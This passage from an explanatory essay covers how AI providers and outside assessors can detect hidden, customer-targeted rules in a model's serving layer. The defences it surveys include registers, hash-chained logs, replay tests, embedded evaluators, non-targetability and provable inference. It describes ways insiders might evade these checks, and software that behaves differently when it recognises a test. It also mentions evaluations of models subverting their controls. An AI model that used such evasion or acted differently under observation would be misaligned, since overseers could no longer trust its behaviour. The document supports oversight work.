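This works well for rules in settings files, but a condition can also be part of the program's code or a trained classifier, where the hospital's name may not appear. A senior manager could also register a rule openly and give a false reason for it. The provider can make this harder by sending each customer the entries that concern it, since the hospital knows whether it asked for a rule about insulin suppliers. The provider may have good reason not to warn a customer under investigation for misuse, so someone else has to check the entries about that customer.

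### A second person's approval

Requiring a second person to approve each change stops an insider who acts alone and catches some honest mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each new model before release, with a separate check that the model in use is the one they approved. The check can use a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes completely if anyone alters the file. A hash of the weights would reveal a swapped model but not a new line in the system prompt, which they mention only in a footnote. To cover the serving layer, the provider would also have to hash the prompts, routing rules, filters and steering vectors.

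Reviewers can miss problems, as when the Claude Code bug passed several human and automated reviews. If one reviewer stops half of all harmful changes, a second who is equally effective and works independently raises the share to 75%, but a second who trusts the first's judgment adds nothing.

A senior insider may be able to get around a review by choosing the reviewer, pressuring a subordinate or declaring an emergency. Providers need an emergency route because some faults can't wait for a review. They can limit its misuse by making emergency changes expire after a day unless someone in another department approves them.

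### Logs that show tampering

Approval records are of little use if an insider can rewrite them later. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before. If someone alters an entry from March, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the provider should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. The rewritten log would then not match the auditor's copy.

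Banerjee and Aarne want such records to show who approved a deployment, what tests it went through and how the model should behave. For this purpose, the log should also show which configuration handled each request. The serving software should write and number these entries automatically, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

A manager in charge of logging could hide a change by having less detail recorded or old entries deleted sooner. The typical workplace fraud lasts 12 months before detection, so a provider that keeps its logs for 30 days would probably lose the evidence of how a change began. The provider can keep logs longer without exposing patients' questions, because each entry needs only the account, the time and a hash of the configuration. At 100 bytes per request, logs for 10 million users sending ten requests a day would take up less than four terabytes a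 year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

### Replaying a request under different settings

In a replay, an engineer runs the same question twice on a copy of the live system, once with the hospital's settings and once with the default ones. Outside testers have to compare answers, which vary by chance, but the engineer can compare what the software prepares before the model answers, including the full prompt, the chosen model and any steering vector. Apart from random trials, these should differ only in ways listed in the register, so a single pair of runs can reveal a rule if the question triggers it. To test the output filters, the engineer can pass the same finished answer through the hospital's filters and the default ones.

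Replay can also catch conditions written in code, which a search of the settings would miss. If a rule affects 1% of the hospital's questions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The hospital sends that many in less than half a week.

The copy has to match the live system closely, down to details like the hour-long pause that triggered the Claude Code bug. A replay will reveal a rule that an insider has removed only if the provider has kept the old configuration. Software that can recognise a replay could behave differently during one, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests.

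A senior manager could block replays by citing the privacy of the hospital's data. The concern is reasonable, but the engineer can avoid it by using invented questions.

### Review by staff outside the serving team

The people who run the serving layer are best placed to misuse it, and they may have stopped noticing odd rules. Staff from security or internal audit may spot rules the serving team overlooks, and may catch several of its members working together to misuse the layer. These reviewers need their own access to the software and logs, because an extract prepared by the serving team could leave out the rule they are looking for.

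These reviewers can also measure how well the other checks work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples in training data to see whether the filters catch them. A security team could add harmless, unapproved rules for an invented customer and record how long colleagues take to find them. If colleagues found all 20 planted rules, the true detection rate for rules of that kind would probably be at least 86%. The test would be weaker evidence that they would find a rule the security team hadn't thought of.

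Executives are harder to check because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Reviewers should therefore report to the board or its audit committee, although this won't help if board members are involved. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that many security measures slow down work, and that dividing knowledge between teams can concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

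### What xAI and Anthropic changed

After Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget reports that the company also promised a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes too, but because someone had bypassed the earlier review, these would help only if the software blocked any change that hadn't gone through them.

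xAI did publish prompts that month. But a published prompt doesn't prove that the live system uses it, and it needn't reveal what other software does. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies by Grok on outdated code upstream of the model. A public copy of the general prompt also wouldn't show a rule for one customer.

After the 100-word limit in Claude Code's system prompt reduced the quality of the tool's work, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines by removing them. It promised a waiting period, wider testing and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable. It also built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

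These measures are designed to catch faults that affect many users. A broad test of the standard prompt wouldn't trigger a rule limited to the pharmacist's hospital. The audit tools might help more if a provider extended them to customers' individual settings. Gradual release limits the harm from a bad change, but outside testers could mistake it for targeting.

### Outside assessors with inside access

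Some AI companies now let outside assessors work on their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants assessors to study that material and publish their conclusions.

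METR's team has six members, who have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require it to remove information in a few agreed categories, including customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

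The comparison with Anthropic's risk teams doesn't establish whether METR may inspect the serving rules for individual customers. Even if METR is allowed to, the restriction on customer data could keep it from naming the hospital publicly. The hospital might then read that METR had found an unexplained rule without learning that the rule targeted the hospital itself. A contract could prevent this by requiring the provider to tell any affected customer.

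METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what the public may see. It assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on missing evidence. A similar report on serving rules could reassure customers, but they would have to trust METR's judgement.

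OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

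*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each assessment. But the company says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". A rule for the hospital falls outside that focus because it operates in the service that customers use. An assessor might find such a rule in the source code, but nobody has assigned these teams to look for one.

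OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This restriction would matter in an insider case, because employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the workplace frauds in ACFE's study.

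Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) offers a good argument for widening these assignments. It points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model, including whether a company's monitors cover every deployment, as on the model itself. An assessor could compare every customer-specific rule with the register and publish only how many rules nobody could explain. Until someone does this, customers shouldn't assume that anyone has checked their settings just because assessors are present.

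### Making it hard to pick out one user

A company can also design a service so that its staff can't direct a change at a chosen user. This property, called non-targetability, means that nobody can tamper with one chosen user's service without tampering with the service broadly. Apple made non-targetability a requirement for Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's aim was to protect users' data, but the requirement could also hinder someone who wants to alter one person's answers, because they would have to pick out that person's requests.

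The system relies on attested software. When a server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the software and signs them with a protected key. The user's device checks the signature before it sends a request, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.

The device also checks that the hashes appear in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't secretly remove them. Apple publishes the logged software so that outside researchers can inspect it. If an employee built a special version for one hospital, the hospital's devices wouldn't use it unless it was in the log, where anyone could find it.

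The system also hides who sent each request. A relay run by another company forwards the request without the user's network address. The device uses a single-use token to prove that it's allowed to use the service. Apple signs this token without seeing its contents, so it can't later link the token to an account. The software that chooses a server therefore has no information about who sent the request.

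Suppose an insider tampers with ten of 10,000 servers despite these checks. If the system assigns requests at random, each of the pharmacist's questions has a 0.1% chance of reaching one of the ten, and if the pharmacist asks 100 questions, there is about a 10% chance that at least one does. To alter half of the pharmacist's answers, the insider would have to tamper with half the servers, which would also alter about half of everyone else's answers. Other users and outside testers would then be much more likely to notice.

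Meta also lists non-targetability as a requirement for Private Processing, which it announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp. The system combines attested servers with an outside relay. Google's Private AI Compute, introduced the same year, uses attested hardware and relays that hide network addresses.

These measures don't stop a published version from treating topics differently. If the logged software contained a rule favouring one insulin supplier, every server could apply it to anyone who asked about insulin. Researchers could look for the rule, but they might not recognise it in a classifier or a model's weights. The text of a request can also identify its sender, for example if the hospital's instructions include the hospital's name.

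| What the hidden rule depends on | Does hiding the user's identity prevent it? | Could researchers find it in the published software? |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist's account | Yes, if the request contains no other clue | Yes, if it is in readable code |
| The user's country | Only if the relay and the token also hide the country | Yes, if it is in readable code |
| The topic of insulin | No | Perhaps not, if it is in a classifier or the weights |
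| The hospital's name in the text | No | Perhaps not, if it is in a classifier or the weights |

The protection also depends on what the hashes cover. If a server downloads prompts or routing rules after it starts, someone could change them without changing the logged software, unless the checks include them. An altered update could also make the user's own device skip the checks.

Business customers often want their provider to recognise them. The hospital may need its own instructions and usage limits, and providers need to stop repeat abusers or give vetted security experts fewer refusals. A token could show that someone belongs to an approved group without giving a name, but a few such details together may match only a small number of people. If 16% of 10 million users live in one country, a tenth of those have a certain plan, and one in 1,000 of those have special clearance, only 160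 people match all three, fewer than the hospital's staff. The hospital could use its own software to add its instructions to each request, so the provider wouldn't need to store a rule for it.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs may eventually let customers check a model without relying on special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone did a calculation correctly, which others can check without repeating the calculation or seeing its secret parts. These proofs could reveal that a provider or an attacker had swapped in another model.

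In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead of proof at 70 to 95 times, which is far too high to prove every answer. If customers picked one answer in 1,000 for proof after receiving it, the average overhead would be less than 10%.

Proof that the approved model wrote an answer would not rule out a targeted change, because the serving layer could have added a sentence about insulin suppliers to the pharmacist's question. The customer would also need proof of the full input, the routing and anything the software did to the answer afterwards.

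### A pledge against hidden changes

Technical proof of a whole service is still some way off, so Forethought proposes that companies start with promises. A company would pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. It would have to disclose any that it does use prominently, not only in an obscure section of a system card. An employee who discovered a hidden intervention could then treat it as a breach worth reporting outside the company.

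The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 shows why promises that cover only the model aren't enough. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so. Forethought argues that the safeguard plausibly went against this commitment, even though the aims of the model's training hadn't changed. Forethought's proposed "system spec" would therefore cover the whole AI system. Alternatively, a company could declare that its existing standards apply equally to every deployment.

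A rogue employee would ignore a pledge, but the pledge would make the employee's rule harder to excuse as authorised policy. An unexplained rule naming a single customer was earlier estimated to have a one in three chance of being malicious. If a pledge and a register eliminated nine in ten of the innocent rules of this kind, that chance would rise to about five in six, and an investigator would have a much stronger reason to act.

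Personalisation, staged releases and local versions all change answers under some condition. A useful system spec would name the kinds of condition the company uses and say what each can change. Saying only that "responses may vary between users" would cover them all but tell customers almost nothing. The spec needn't list the hospital's private settings, because the hospital and an assessor could check those against the register.

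Forethought accepts that voluntary promises give rather weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually. Until then, a system spec would at least give testers a published baseline, and a pledge would give employees a clear standard to apply.

Companies also have reasons to keep some safeguards secret. Full details of a filter for dangerous biology could help someone get around it, and customers suspected of misuse might change tactics if told they were being watched. However, a company can usually disclose that a safeguard exists, and what happens to the requests it flags, without publishing exactly what triggers it. Telling users each time a safeguard alters an answer is harder, because it could enable the probing that worried Anthropic with Fable 5.

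A pledge could allow an exception for such cases if staff outside the serving team approve each secret rule, an independent assessor can inspect it, and it expires unless those staff renew it. The company could also publish a hash of the rule combined with a random number on the day the rule takes effect. Outsiders couldn't work out the rule from the hash, but they could count the secret rules. When the company later published the rule and the number, anyone could confirm that they matched the hash.

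These conditions would place little burden on a secret safeguard that applies to anyone who asks, such as one against help with making pathogens. A secret rule that names one hospital should need a stronger justification and a date by which the provider must tell the hospital about it.
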